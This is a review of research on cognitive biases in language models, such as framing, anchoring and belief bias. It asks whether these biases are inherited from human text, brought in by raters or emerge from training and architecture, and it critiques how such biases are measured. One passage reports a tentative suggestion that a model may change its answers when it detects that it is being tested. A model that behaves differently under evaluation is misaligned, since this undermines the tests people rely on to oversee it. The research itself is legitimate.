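# Inherited and emergent cognitive biases in language models, and whether error management theory predicts them

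## What does it mean for a language model to inherit a bias or to develop its own?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word comes next. When researchers give these models the tests that psychologists use on people, the models show some human cognitive biases but not others, along with some distortions that people do not have. A model may have inherited a bias from human writing, or developed it because of how it was built, trained and rewarded. The difference matters in practice because cleaner text will not remove a bias that comes from the network's design. It also matters for theories of why biases exist, such as error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours biases towards the less harmful of two possible errors.

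### One bias and the standard it violates

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment or choice caused by something that should not matter under a stated standard of rationality. The usual example is a study by McNeil and colleagues (1982), which asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces the wording. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Others read the same outcomes stated as deaths, with 10 people dying during surgery or soon after it, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five. The radiation figures also came in both versions, and they showed no deaths during treatment but fewer patients alive after five years than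 with surgery.

Both groups had the same facts, but 18% of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same outcome, so the difference in preferences violates what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They regarded this as the one principle of rational choice that every theorist accepted.

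The psychologist Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, rejects invariance as a general norm, using almost the same case as the lung-cancer problem. A patient who hears that 90% are alive five years after heart surgery still needs to know how many survive without it. Speakers tend to choose the survival wording when the alternative is worse, so a listener can sensibly take the wording as a hint. The objection has less force against the lung-cancer problem, where respondents had full figures for the alternative treatment. But it matters for language models, since a model could learn the same inference from the way people write. Whether the resulting shift counts as a bias depends on the standard, so the definition requires the standard to be stated.

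Language models can change their advice when the same odds are worded differently. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in which OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended lung-cancer surgery in 75% of answers when given survival statistics and 12% when given mortality statistics. Earlier studies of physicians found a gap of 34 percentage points, compared with 63 for GPT-4. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the same problem. Both models are now old. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 scenarios and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. Replacing a chance of success with the matching chance of failure changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons, but switched it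 between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording.

### How developers train a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its internal settings, called weights, start out random, and developers adjust them using an enormous body of text, the corpus, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

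The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model further on examples of instructions paired with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

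Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. A program scores each answer, so no person's taste affects that score. This stage is central to training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Most of these points involve human material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites human-made text, human-defined instructions and human feedback as reasons to expect human biases in the resulting model. These inputs could introduce biases, but whether training preserves a bias or averages it away depends on how the model is scored during the prediction stage.

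### Why prediction copies what people write

Imagine a corpus in which the survival version of the lung-cancer problem appears many times, and the writer goes on to choose surgery in 82% of cases and radiation in 18%, the proportions in Tversky and Kahneman's data. A model gives surgery the probability p. Its loss, the penalty that training reduces, is −ln p when the text continues with surgery and −ln(1 − p) when it continues with radiation. The average is

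L(p) = −0.82 ln p − 0.18 ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.693. At p = 0.99 it is 0.837, because each of the rare radiation cases then adds a large loss. The loss is lowest at p = 0.82, where it is 0.471, because the slope, −0.82/p + 0.18/(1 − p), is zero only there. The same algebra shows that, for any frequency, the loss is lowest only when p equals that frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) informally defines proper rules as those that give a forecaster the best score for predicting the true probabilities.

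After the mortality version, 56% of writers choose surgery. A model minimizes its loss by giving surgery a probability of 0.82 after one wording and 0.56 after the other, for an average loss of 0.579 if the two wordings are equally common. A model that satisfied invariance by giving 0.69 after both would have an average loss of 0.619. Training therefore penalizes the rational model more than the biased one, as long as the writers were biased.

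This argument describes only the best possible score. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that such losses can produce a well-calibrated model given enough training data, but that a complex model may also reach a low loss through accuracy and remain badly calibrated. The relevant frequencies are also those in the text, which may not match what people do in a laboratory. For example, training on a corpus full of psychology textbooks that explain the framing trap would reward a different continuation.

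In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that base models come close to the ideal, at least on factual questions. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss. They argue that training should make such an easy improvement. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were indeed well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that any given bias was copied from the training data.

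Training that rewards correct answers has a different optimum, which is to always give the likelier answer. Suppose one of two answers is right 82% of the time, and the model gives that answer with probability p. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is 0.82p + 0.18(1 − p), or 0.18 + 0.64p, which is highest at p = 1. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks the calibration of base models, as this arithmetic would suggest.

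### Inherited, emergent and rater-borne

An inherited bias is one a model has because the human text it learned from contains it. An emergent bias arises from the model's own training objective, architecture or reward. A rater-borne bias enters through people's ratings of model answers, so it is human in origin but does not come from the text corpus.

An informal version of this distinction appeared in an early forum post about gpt-3.5-turbo. The author asked the model how much a company should spend on a workplace problem and found that the suggested sum did not rise in proportion to the share of staff affected. The author reasoned that the model had either inherited this insensitivity from its data or independently developed a useful rule of thumb. This section uses "emergent" more broadly, to include by-products of a model's design that are of no use.

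Later accounts each list three causes of bias. *PhDGPT* (2024) lists the network's architecture, its training data and its training algorithm. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces cognitive biases to human errors in the pre-training text, to architectural features that favour some positions in the input, and to RLHF, which amplifies biases by fitting the model to biased raters. Neither list is quite complete. *PhDGPT* does not list raters separately, and the survey attributes weak working memory and similar deficits to the prediction objective but does not list that objective as a cause of bias. Together, the two accounts give four sources: text, raters, objective and reward, and architecture.

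A model's architecture can also produce a bias that doesn't come from human writing. In most language models, a rule called causal masking lets each word draw only on the words before it. When many layers with this rule are stacked, an early word influences a later one both directly and through every word in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified network with no other information about position, influence concentrates on the first word as layers are added, whatever that word means.

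Much of the literature uses "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow. Nakkiran and colleagues distinguish this sense from their own in a footnote, where they use the word for a regularity that arises implicitly from training. This report's usage is close to theirs, so an emergent bias may be present in even the smallest model, and a bias that appears only in large models may still be inherited.

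A bias is inherited if the same network, trained in the same way on text without the bias, would not have it. This counterfactual test is useful because every inherited bias is also learned through the training objective, so one could call them all emergent in some sense.

### Cases that are hard to place

Rater-borne bias is the most important of these, because a two-way scheme misclassifies it. Tuned models write less varied text than their base models, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that traces this narrowing partly to raters who favour familiar text, a preference called typicality bias. The narrowing looks like an emergent bias because it appears after tuning, but it comes partly from human preference. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public arena for comparing models, lists other known distortions in ratings, including the undue weight raters give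 to the opening of an answer.

A reward model can then exaggerate the raters' bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly a superficial feature of an answer correlates with human preference and with the reward model's preference. Where the correlation with the reward model's preference is higher, it makes sense to call the part of the bias already present in human preferences rater-borne and the excess emergent.

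Some biases are hard to classify as either inherited or developed by the model. Reward models should score helpfulness and harmlessness, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten models tested gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. People also come to like what they encounter often. The pattern could have come from the raters or from the training text of the language model that a reward model is typically built from, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured option C even when all four options in a multiple-choice question were blank. The cause is unclear here too, since the models may have learned from exam papers in which C is a common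 answer, or tuning may have fixed an arbitrary habit.

If people wrote the sample answers in the instruction data and those answers contain a bias, the bias is inherited because the model learned it from human text, even though it did so late in training.

### The sign each source should leave

| Source | Kind of bias | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Inherited | Present in the base model; varies with the corpus or the language |
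| People's ratings | Rater-borne | Appears or grows only after tuning on ratings; varies with who rates |
| Objective or reward | Emergent | Survives a change of text; if the reward is the cause, appears only after tuning |
| Architecture | Emergent | Survives a change of text; may be visible before any training |

The last row allows the cleanest test, because an untrained network has had no exposure to text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that networks with random weights already favour certain words by orders of magnitude, and that traces of this preference persist through training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds that the middle of a long input has less influence than its two ends before training, and still does after 100 training steps. That is very little training, so the result is better evidence of where the pattern comes from than of whether it lasts.

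A good experiment for testing whether a model inherits a bias from raters makes everything before the ratings neutral. In one set-up, *BA-DPO* (2026) gives simulated annotators preferences for names that suggest a gender or race, but starts with a model that signs its answers with each group of names equally often. Any imbalance in the tuned model must then come from the preference stage.

Variation by language is weaker evidence of where a bias came from. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, nearly every model overwhelmingly picked the positively framed of two equivalent options, except Qwen-3.6 when tested in English. A difference between languages suggests that the bias came from pretraining text, but tuning data also differ between languages.

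A bias's origin is easiest to mistake when the bias appears only after tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) scores biases from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the human direction. One bias it measures is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base model T5 scored −0.03 and its tuned version 0.50. Another model, OLMo, went from 0.04 to −0.32, the opposite of the human direction. These changes don't show that tuning created the biases, because a base model that barely follows instructions may score near zero whatever it has absorbed. The paper therefore distinguishes a latent bias, acquired during text prediction, from the observed bias that tuning brings out. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to tune each base model on the other's instruction data, a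 method they call cross-tuning.

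## How is a cognitive bias measured in a language model, and when does the score mislead?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires a score for each bias, which the best-known early tests did not produce. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short scenarios, or vignettes, many from famous psychology experiments. One describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second, as people tend to, although it cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six.

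Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training data probably contained these scenarios, and they found that its answers stopped resembling people's after small changes, so they did not conclude that it thinks like a person. In one task, the solver must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 answered correctly when the cards were in the order A, K, 4, 7 but incorrectly when the order was 4, 7, A, K. In another vignette, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, and GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, even though the city has no black cabs. A more basic problem is that a bias is a shift, which takes two measurements to detect, and a single vignette provides only one.

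### Paired prompts and a signed score

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Simon Malberg and colleagues, tests 30 biases, chosen mainly by how often management research mentions them. Each bias has a control template and a treatment template, which differ only in the element that should produce the bias. GPT-4o generated 200 scenarios about managers in 25 industry groups and filled the gaps in the templates. With five variations per scenario for each bias, this produced 30,000 tests. Twenty models answered the control and treatment prompts separately, reasoning freely before choosing an option. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

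Anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned beforehand, shows how a test works. In the published example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide how much to allocate to promoting a new service. There are 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is the same except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If a₁ is the answer to the control prompt and a₂ the answer to the treatment prompt, the score is

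m = k(|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|).

Here y₁ and y₂ are reference points on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, to correct for the order of the options. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value again means a bias in the human direction. For simplicity, suppose the anchor is 90% and is the reference point for both answers, and k is 1.

| Answer without anchor | Answer with anchor | Distances from 90 | Score |
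|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 50 and 20 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 40% | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 50 and 70 | −0.29 |
| 0% | 80% | 90 and 10 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 and 0 | 1 |

When the model moves towards the anchor, the score is the share of the distance that it covers, so a move of ten points in the last row scores higher than a move of 80 points in the row above. The score also depends on the reference point, which Malberg and colleagues set to zero for most of the biases. With a reference point of zero, the first row would score 30/70, or 0.43, instead of 0.60. A score of 0.4 on one bias and 0.2 on another therefore does not mean that the first is twice as strong.

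Across the 20 models, the average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for the framing effect. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Counting biased answers

In a larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used a different measure. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases. They filled each template in 25 ways and wrote each result at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. They collected about 2.8 million responses from 45 models, testing some models at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The models answered in their own words, and software inferred the chosen option from which options the response mentioned and whether the nearby words were positive or negative.

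On average, the models' answers were consistent with a bias in between 17.8% of cases (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 57.3% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba). There was no neutral version of the prompt to provide a baseline rate to subtract, so these figures do not separate bias from guessing. One example question describes people who start laughing as you enter a room and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Only "neither" counts as unbiased, so a model that picked at random would be scored as biased two times in three. The 57.3% may therefore mostly reflect guessing.

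### Tests that the model has read about

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can reproduce the published result without having the bias. It can also recall the right answer, which hides a bias it does have. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) proposed checking for this by replacing Linda with a man called Bob in a worked example in the prompt. If accuracy falls after the change, the model was relying on the name.

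Models seem to have learned what standard psychological tests measure better than they have learned the exact wording. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. GPT-5 supplied the missing keyword in 79% of the items. When asked to answer so as to reach a given score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about two. But when asked for an item by its number, the average model gave a version no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would be. The study did not cover bias vignettes, though the famous ones are at least as easy to find online.

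*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) suggests that new wording alone does not solve the problem. Bose ran classic experiments in their textbook form and with invented content, and either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task. The framing effect here is the share of answers that choose a sure option when it is described as a gain, minus the share that choose it when it is described as a loss. In people it is about 0.50. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 0.02 on both versions when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the score rose to 0.62 on the textbook version and 0.79 on the invented one.

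If the model were recalling the textbook answer, the effect should be larger on the textbook version. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show, or changed its behaviour because it detected a test. The result comes from one model and a single pair of scenarios. A second case looks more like recall. When told to be agreeable and told which experiment it was in, Llama 3.3 70B followed a unanimous but wrong majority in 46% of trials about the lengths of lines, but in 4% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines.

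A model could show a framing effect only because it has read descriptions of framing experiments, which complicates the idea of an inherited bias. The effect would then come from human text about the bias rather than from people's biased choices. Removing the psychology textbooks from the corpus would remove the effect, but removing the biased choices would not. Few studies can distinguish these two sources. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review by Anthis and colleagues, in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

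### Labels, order and missing answers

The format of a question can produce a pattern that looks like a preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In the original data, the option that spared more people was "Case 1" 6,256 times and "Case 2" only 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to care about saving more lives. It would also seem to prefer pets to humans, because the option that spared pets was also "Case 1" more often. These are moral dilemmas rather than tests of cognitive bias, but any test that forces a choice between labelled options has the same weakness.

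Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B, which had slightly favoured "Case 1", now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. Llama 3.1 70B was steadier on a balanced set of dilemmas. With the "Case" labels, minor changes to the prompt changed its answer 16% of the time on average. Even so, it gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

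Balancing the order of the answer options stops a fixed habit, such as always picking "(B)", from looking like a preference, but it does not make the test informative. A model with that habit will score about zero, the same as a model that weighs the options and has no bias.

Some tests also define a bias partly by the order of the evidence. In their battery, Malberg and colleagues test for conservatism, the failure to revise a belief enough when new evidence arrives, by presenting three points in favour of one option and then three in favour of another. A model that still prefers the first option counts as conservative. But a model that gives more weight to early text would get the same score, and the proof about causal masking described above shows how a network's design could cause this. The score could therefore reflect either an inherited reluctance to revise beliefs or an emergent position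 bias.

Missing answers can distort a score too. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. The software at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers because it looked for straight apostrophes and the refusals contained curly ones. After fixing this, Bose found that the model had refused 24% of the time in one condition, but only about 2% when the prompt gave it a personality. The remaining answers are therefore not a fair basis for comparing the conditions. In the Malberg battery, the smallest Llama model had one of the lowest average bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33% of tests.

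### What averages hide

Malberg and colleagues compared models overall by dropping the sign of each score before averaging. The average model scored 0.36 on this measure, while a program that picked options at random scored 0.54, higher than any of the models. The random program's signed average was about zero, as it should be. Its absolute score was high because two unrelated answers usually differ, and any difference raises the score, whether or not bias caused it. If two answers fall at random on a scale that starts at zero, the smaller is on average half the larger, so the expected absolute score is about 0.5. Absolute scores therefore mix bias with inconsistency, and a model can lower its score just by becoming more consistent.

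Signed averages can instead understate bias because opposite shifts cancel out. A model that shifts by 0.5 in half of the scenarios and by −0.5 in the rest averages zero, even though the biasing element changed its answer every time. Averaging over models also hides differences between them. The mean score for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the majority, was 0.33, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 and Mistral Small 0.01.

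A large number of prompts can also give a false sense of precision. The Malberg battery has 1,000 tests for each bias, but they all share one pair of templates, so an oddity in the wording affects every one of them. The 5,000 anchoring prompts of Knipper and colleagues come from 40 templates, with 125 prompts from each. If the answers to two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered data gives

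5,000 / (1 + 124 × 0.5) ≈ 79.

The 5,000 prompts would then carry about as much information as 79 unrelated ones. The true correlation may be lower, but the example shows why adding templates helps more than adding ways to fill them. A 2026 study by Pagliaro, which Bose summarises, measured this problem directly across eleven biases and eight models. The wording of the prompt was the largest source of uncertainty for most biases, and many apparent effects failed a test that accounted for it.

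### The choice of standard

Some answers count as biased only because the scoring standard is questionable. Knipper and colleagues illustrate one bias with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They treat the sure option as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, allows people to value each extra coin less than the one before. Someone who owns 60 coins and values money by its logarithm should take the sure 100, since its expected utility is ln 160, or 5.08, while the gamble's is 0.8 ln 260 + 0.2 ln 10, or 4.91.

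Another of their examples, meant to illustrate representativeness bias, is harder to defend. The model is told about an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and is asked which is the therapist. The supposedly unbiased answer is that either is equally likely. But if electricians wear overalls even slightly more often than therapists do, the person in overalls is more likely to be the electrician. In the classic cases of this bias, people ignore how common each group is, but here there is exactly one of each. On representativeness overall, the models gave the supposedly biased answer slightly more than half the time, and some of those answers may have been sound inferences.

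Anchoring raises the same issue. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B about real quantities that it knew, the anchor had no effect. When the quantities were invented, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose notes that this may be rational, since the model had no other information. The Malberg scenarios deliberately contain no other numbers, so part of their anchoring score may have the same explanation. Telling the model that the anchor was drawn at random would rule out that explanation.

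The human answer matters as much as the rational one when studying where a model's bias comes from. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) sorts answers into rational, human-like and neither, which separates a model's own errors from those it shares with people. Even a human-like answer may come from a different process than a person's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, wrote new shopping choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand.

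All 12 models chose the better product more often when it was a treat, as people do. The study tests the theory that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes, but a score based on choices alone would have shown a close match with people.

### Scores in conversation

The batteries above present each question on its own, but most people use these models in conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 on nine biases from the Malberg battery. The model saw the question alone, after a neutral message from the user, or after a message in which the user showed one of the nine biases. The study used 300 biased messages for each of the 81 pairings of the user's bias with the bias being tested in the model,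 or 24,300 in total, and a panel of three language models screened them all.

Scores from single prompts did not carry over to questions that followed another message. Llama 3.1 8B's average absolute score was 0.35 on the question alone, 0.44 after a neutral message and 0.40 after a biased one. A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the fourth-highest score on single prompts and the lowest after a neutral message. After a biased message, six models scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than on the question alone. The user's particular bias made little difference, so a user who showed anchoring, for example, did not make the model especially prone to anchoring. Only the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, rose consistently in all eight models.

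It is less certain that the models became more biased. Weerasekara and colleagues used absolute scores, and all seven increases after a neutral message brought the score closer to 0.54, the score for random answers on the full battery. The scores would also rise if an extra message only made the answers more random. The scoring method is also unclear, because the main text gives the Malberg formula while the appendix describes marks of 0, 0.5 and 1.

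### What a test of origin needs

Sun et al. and Weerasekara et al. tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot show whether a bias came from the pretraining text or from the instruction tuning. Finding the origin requires testing the base model too. Base models do not reliably answer questions, but researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Sun et al. did this for the ten models that allowed it, and the same method works on a base model if the item is written as ordinary text for the model to continue.

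Each bias should be tested with many new, independent items that don't mention the experiment they come from. As a further check, Bose proposes giving the experiment the wrong name. If describing a conformity task as a study of anchoring makes the model follow the anchor, the name is driving the behaviour.

The scores need their signs. Without them, OLMo's reversal on belief bias after tuning would look like a human bias growing eightfold.

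Finally, the test needs several training runs. A random seed sets a model's starting weights or the order in which it sees the data, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different biases. *Shachi* (2025), which reran the Malberg battery, averaged its results over three seeds, but those seeds changed only the order of the answer options. Suppose a bias score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one run of each recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. Averaging over five runs of each recipe reduces that standard deviation to 0.06, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

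## Which biases come from human text?

Few studies have repeated a model's training to find where its biases come from. For cognitive biases, the main exception is the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues. The same group had earlier found stronger biases in tuned models than in base models, which could mean that tuning creates biases or only that it brings out biases the base models already had.

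### Swapping the instruction data

The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, and the instruction datasets that had turned each into an assistant. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each base model separately on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination, producing twelve tuned models. To save money, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On a broad knowledge test, models tuned this way on their original datasets still achieved at least 85% of the gains from full tuning.

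If instruction data cause the biases, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after instruction tuning on the same dataset. If pretraining causes them, each base model should keep its own pattern whichever dataset it is tuned on. The researchers proposed that pretraining creates a latent bias, and that tuning and chance affect how much of it is observed. They assumed, but did not test, that the random seed changes only the observed bias.

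To compare whole patterns, they described each model by a bias vector, a list of its scores on 32 biases. Thirty came from the Malberg battery. The other two were belief bias and the certainty effect, the preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average. They then measured how well the models fell into groups. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

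s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when the grouping is meaningless. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times, only the grouping by base model scored reliably above chance.

The separation is still weak, since models with different base models were on average only 12% further apart than models that shared one. When the researchers used 6,000 scenario scores instead of 32 averages, the gap between the two groupings narrowed, with values of 0.066 and 0.034. Both groupings now beat chance, so the instruction data had an effect too.

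Individual biases did not all follow the same rule. These are average scores over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect varied with the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, varied with the instruction data. It was positive in all six runs with Tulu-2 and near zero or negative in all six with Flan. Among 32 biases, one or two such patterns could easily arise by chance, but a result for all 32 together cannot show where any single bias came from.

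The developers' fully tuned releases match this table only on belief bias, which stayed positive for T5 and negative for OLMo. On framing, T5 scored 0.44 and OLMo 0.35, so the large gap between the base models disappeared. On loss aversion, both scored about zero.

Chance also had a large effect on some scores. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 that differed only in their seed scored 0.10, −0.03 and −0.68 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages still correlated with the released model's scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

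### Everything that counts as pretraining

Song and colleagues cite the cross-tuning experiment as evidence that models inherit biases from their pretraining data. The design doesn't support so strong a claim, because OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their training text. OLMo processes text from left to right and was trained to predict the next word. T5 has a separate component that processes the whole input in both directions, and it was trained to fill in gaps. T5 is also larger. Any of these differences could explain why the two models kept separate bias patterns.

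A replication with two base models that are more alike rules out some of these alternatives. Itzhak and colleagues used six models from online that other groups had made by fully tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Both base models were trained to predict the next word, are about the same size and share most of their design, although Mistral limits how far back in the text each layer can attend. Grouping by base model again gave a higher silhouette score (0.096) than grouping by tuning data (0.014), so the result does not depend on the unusual contrast between OLMo and T5.

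However, six models are too few to rule out chance. There are ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even if the split by base model were the best of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Outsiders also can't check whether the two corpora differ in a way that would explain the biases, because neither developer has published its training text.

Chance also affects pretraining, and each base model in these experiments comes from a single run. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotypes in ten small models trained on the same text with different random seeds. Overall stereotype scores had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, a category with relatively few test items, differed by as much as 19 points between runs. Two base models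 could therefore differ on a particular bias even if they were trained on the same text.

### Changing the corpus

The direct test would be to pretrain the same network on different texts and then tune every copy the same way. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive. Yahia and colleagues came close by using models that other researchers had released, including 25 that differed only in their pretraining text. They also followed several models through training by examining more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies that developers save along the way.

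The tests use pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language skills. It changed little after that, including during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

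The researchers then checked whether each model's preferences matched its own training text. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

If "Italy" and "lazy" occur together twice as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 2, or 0.69. If "Italy" and "diligent" occur together as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 0, so the difference in favour of the stereotype is 0.69. Before training, this difference had no relation to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, it predicted them in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, another open model, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This is stronger evidence of inheritance than a resemblance between models and people, because it links a model's preferences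 to patterns in its training text.

Changing the mixture of text had much less consistent effects. Removing Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentence pairs, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. The same quality filter raised a stereotype score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points on another. In five blends of two corpora, the score was 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9% as the second corpus's share rose from 0% to 100% in equal steps. These scores span 2.5 points, but five runs on identical text would span about two points by chance if these models vary between runs as much as the ten smaller ones did.

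The small effects are consistent with human text being the source. Every recipe contained a vast amount of human writing, and the same stereotypes probably appear throughout it, so removing one website leaves plenty of examples. The small effects do suggest that filtering out whole sources is a poor way to remove an inherited bias.

Yahia and colleagues also found something resembling a latent bias inside the models. They added noise to the model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotyped sentence. Then they restored one internal state at a time from an undisturbed run to see which states brought the preference back. States from a base model worked about as well in its tuned version as the tuned version's own, and vice versa. This held in all three model families they tested, so tuning seems to have left the internal form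 of the bias much the same.

Stereotypes are easy to study with this method because they are associations between words, which simple counts can detect. Counting word pairs would not reveal a framing effect, which is a shift between two answers. Nobody has yet run the same corpus and checkpoint checks for a battery of cognitive bias tests.

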